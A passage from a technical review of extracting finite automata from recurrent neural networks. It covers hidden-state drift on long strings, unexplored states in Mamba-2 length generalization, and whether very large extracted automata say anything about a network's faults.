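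These results support the idea that trained networks usually keep different DFA states apart, but they provide little evidence about rare errors. The training strings had 1 to 15 symbols, and the sampled vectors came from validation strings drawn from the same dataset. Drift that crosses a boundary after 300 symbols would not appear in such a sample. Muškardin and colleagues cite an older observation by Zeng and Smyth that the clusters become unstable when the vectors come from longer strings, as we would expect if the vectors drift.

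The starting weights also matter. Muškardin and colleagues built networks directly from automata, so that their vectors formed tight clusters, then added noise to the weights and retrained them. K-means with eight clusters per state separated the states perfectly in 90 of the 95 networks that reached 100% accuracy. This is much better than 58%, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because the 58% comes from a larger group that included networks with accuracies as low as 80%.

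### Automata that outperform their networks

Some extracted automata classify long strings better than the networks they came from, which is further evidence for drift. Wang and colleagues trained a network on Tomita 4, the language of strings without 000. After 70 passes through the training data, it scored 100% on strings of 3 to 15 symbols but less than 1% on strings of 200 symbols. The DFA they extracted from it scored 100% on the long strings.

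Only about one random 200-symbol string in 17 million does not contain 000, so the network should have rejected almost all the long strings. Wang and colleagues do not define the score. If it is accuracy, the network accepted nearly every long string. If it is the F1 score, far fewer wrong acceptances could have produced the same figure.

Extraction by clustering removes drift by replacing each vector with its cluster, so a small deviation can't carry over to the next symbol. In the numerical example, this would be like resetting $h$ to −1 after every 1. If the resulting DFA is correct on long strings, the network had probably learned the right individual steps but accumulated deviations over many of them. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Wang and colleagues also kept only the most common transition from each cluster on each symbol, which removes rare wrong transitions whether or not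 drift caused them.

Even an incorrect DFA can outperform its network on long strings. Wang and colleagues trained two small networks, with nine hidden neurons each, to 100% accuracy on short strings from Tomita 3 and 4. The DFAs they extracted scored only 93% and 98% on the same strings. As the strings got longer, up to 200 symbols, the networks made more mistakes and the DFAs made fewer. But the share of invalid strings also rises with length in both languages, so wrongly rejecting some valid strings lowers a DFA's accuracy less on longer strings. Wang and colleagues give a similar explanation. This result is therefore weaker evidence for drift than the results with correct DFAs.

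### States that training never reached

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, tested a closely related explanation on newer recurrent language models, including Mamba-2. These models predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from a state that they update as they process the text. Their predictions can get much worse once a text is longer than those in training. The paper's "unexplored states hypothesis" is that long texts produce kinds of states that never occurred in training.

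In one Mamba-2 model trained on texts of 2,048 tokens, the spread of the state's values nearly doubled between positions 2,048 and 8,192. To test whether such changes cause the failures, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu gave three models 100 extra training steps, about 0.02% of the original training, in which the models started reading from a state other than the usual all zeros.

| Starting state during extra training | 370 million parameters | 780 million | 1.3 billion |
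|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | slight improvement | no fix | no fix |
| Noise with the mean and spread of real final states | large improvement | large improvement | no fix |
| Final state from an unrelated text | fixed | fixed | fixed |
| Final state from the previous part of the same text | fixed | fixed | fixed |

"Fixed" means that the predictions did not get worse on texts of up to 32,000 tokens. With 500 extra steps, some models reached 128,000.

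The third row is the most informative, because the models read unrelated texts and still learned to handle long ones. They needed training on realistic states, not on long texts. Large state values did not cause the errors, since the repaired models had larger values at almost every position. Their states also changed less after the training length, so the extra training seems to have both reduced the drift and prepared the models for unfamiliar states.

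Predicting text well on average is a much weaker requirement than classifying every string correctly. Including starting states from other sequences in training helped with copying a sequence of symbols, a task with exact answers, but did not solve the problem. A small model trained on sequences of 50 to 100 symbols copied 27% of characters correctly at length 300 without these starting states, and 47% with them.

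The method would also need a change to work on networks that accept or reject strings. In Tomita 1, the string 111 is valid on its own but invalid after a 0. If training on 111 starts from the state that 0 produced, the label must be the one for 0111. Otherwise the network would learn to forget the 0, which it needs to remember to reject 0111.

### Which explanation fits which errors?

Drift builds up over many symbols, so it should mainly cause errors on long strings. A gap in the data can cause an error at any length, including on strings much shorter than most of the training data. The known errors include both kinds:

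| Network | Length of errors, symbols | Training lengths | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email LSTM | 6 to 7 | 0 to 34 | data gap |
| Counting LSTM | 5 to 6 | 0 to 43 | data gap |
| JSON GRU | 4 to 10 | 0 to 74 | probably a data gap |
| Parentheses GRU | 18 | 0 to 73 | unclear |
| Tomita 4 network of Wang and colleagues | 200 | 3 to 15 | drift |
| Two infinite-sequence networks of Pert and colleagues | from about 300 and 345 | 2 to 64 | drift |

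The training data explains the JSON errors less well than the email ones. Seven of the eight JSON errors don't end in a closing bracket, and deleting the last bracket of a valid list is a simple alteration. But some of the training lists were long, and a random deletion in a long list seldom removes the last symbol, so the network may have been trained on few short examples of this mistake.

Either explanation could account for the parentheses error, in which the GRU accepts a string that opens nine parentheses and closes eight. The training data contained few deeply nested strings, which suggests a data gap. Drift could also contribute, even though the string has only 18 symbols, if the regions for neighboring depths are narrow. The string has a letter between its eighth and ninth opening parentheses, and a small shift from that letter might cause the miscount.

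The table can't show which cause is more common, because the search method largely determined the length of the errors found. Refinement-based search returns short strings where possible, while length tests use only long ones.

The two explanations also overlap. A short, unusual string may produce a state vector that never occurred in training, and so may a long, ordinary one. One could check this for 25.net by measuring how far its state vector is from those of the training strings.

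### Does a huge automaton matter?

An automaton with thousands of states may mostly describe how a network treats strings that nobody would send. Marzouk raises this objection to extraction in general. For a network that classifies sentences as positive or negative, the usual methods give "Be to tree" the same importance as "I am happy". Marzouk proposes adding a language model that assigns each string a probability, so that extraction focuses on likely ones.

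Weiss and colleagues reply that every state is still based on the network's own classifications. This answers the suspicion that the extra states are an artifact of the method, but it doesn't show that they matter when the network is used.

The number of states doesn't show how many faults a network has either. In the drift example, an exact DFA for the network needs 335 states, while the target needs two. One of the 335 accepts, and the others each represent a number of 1s since the last 0, from 0 to 333. All the extra states come from the 0.003 added at each step, and they make no difference until a string has at least 335 symbols.

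Dave and colleagues treat large automata as a weakness of L\*. They stopped training some networks early, at accuracies of 90% or less, and L\* then produced automata with over 100 states for Tomita 5 and 6. Clustering produced automata close in size to the targets. But an automaton that matches the target leaves out the network's errors, and these networks misclassified at least a tenth of the test strings.

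The objection is weaker for the individual strings that Weiss and colleagues found. A person can easily leave the @ out of an email address, and a connection that fails partway through a message can cut off a list's closing bracket.
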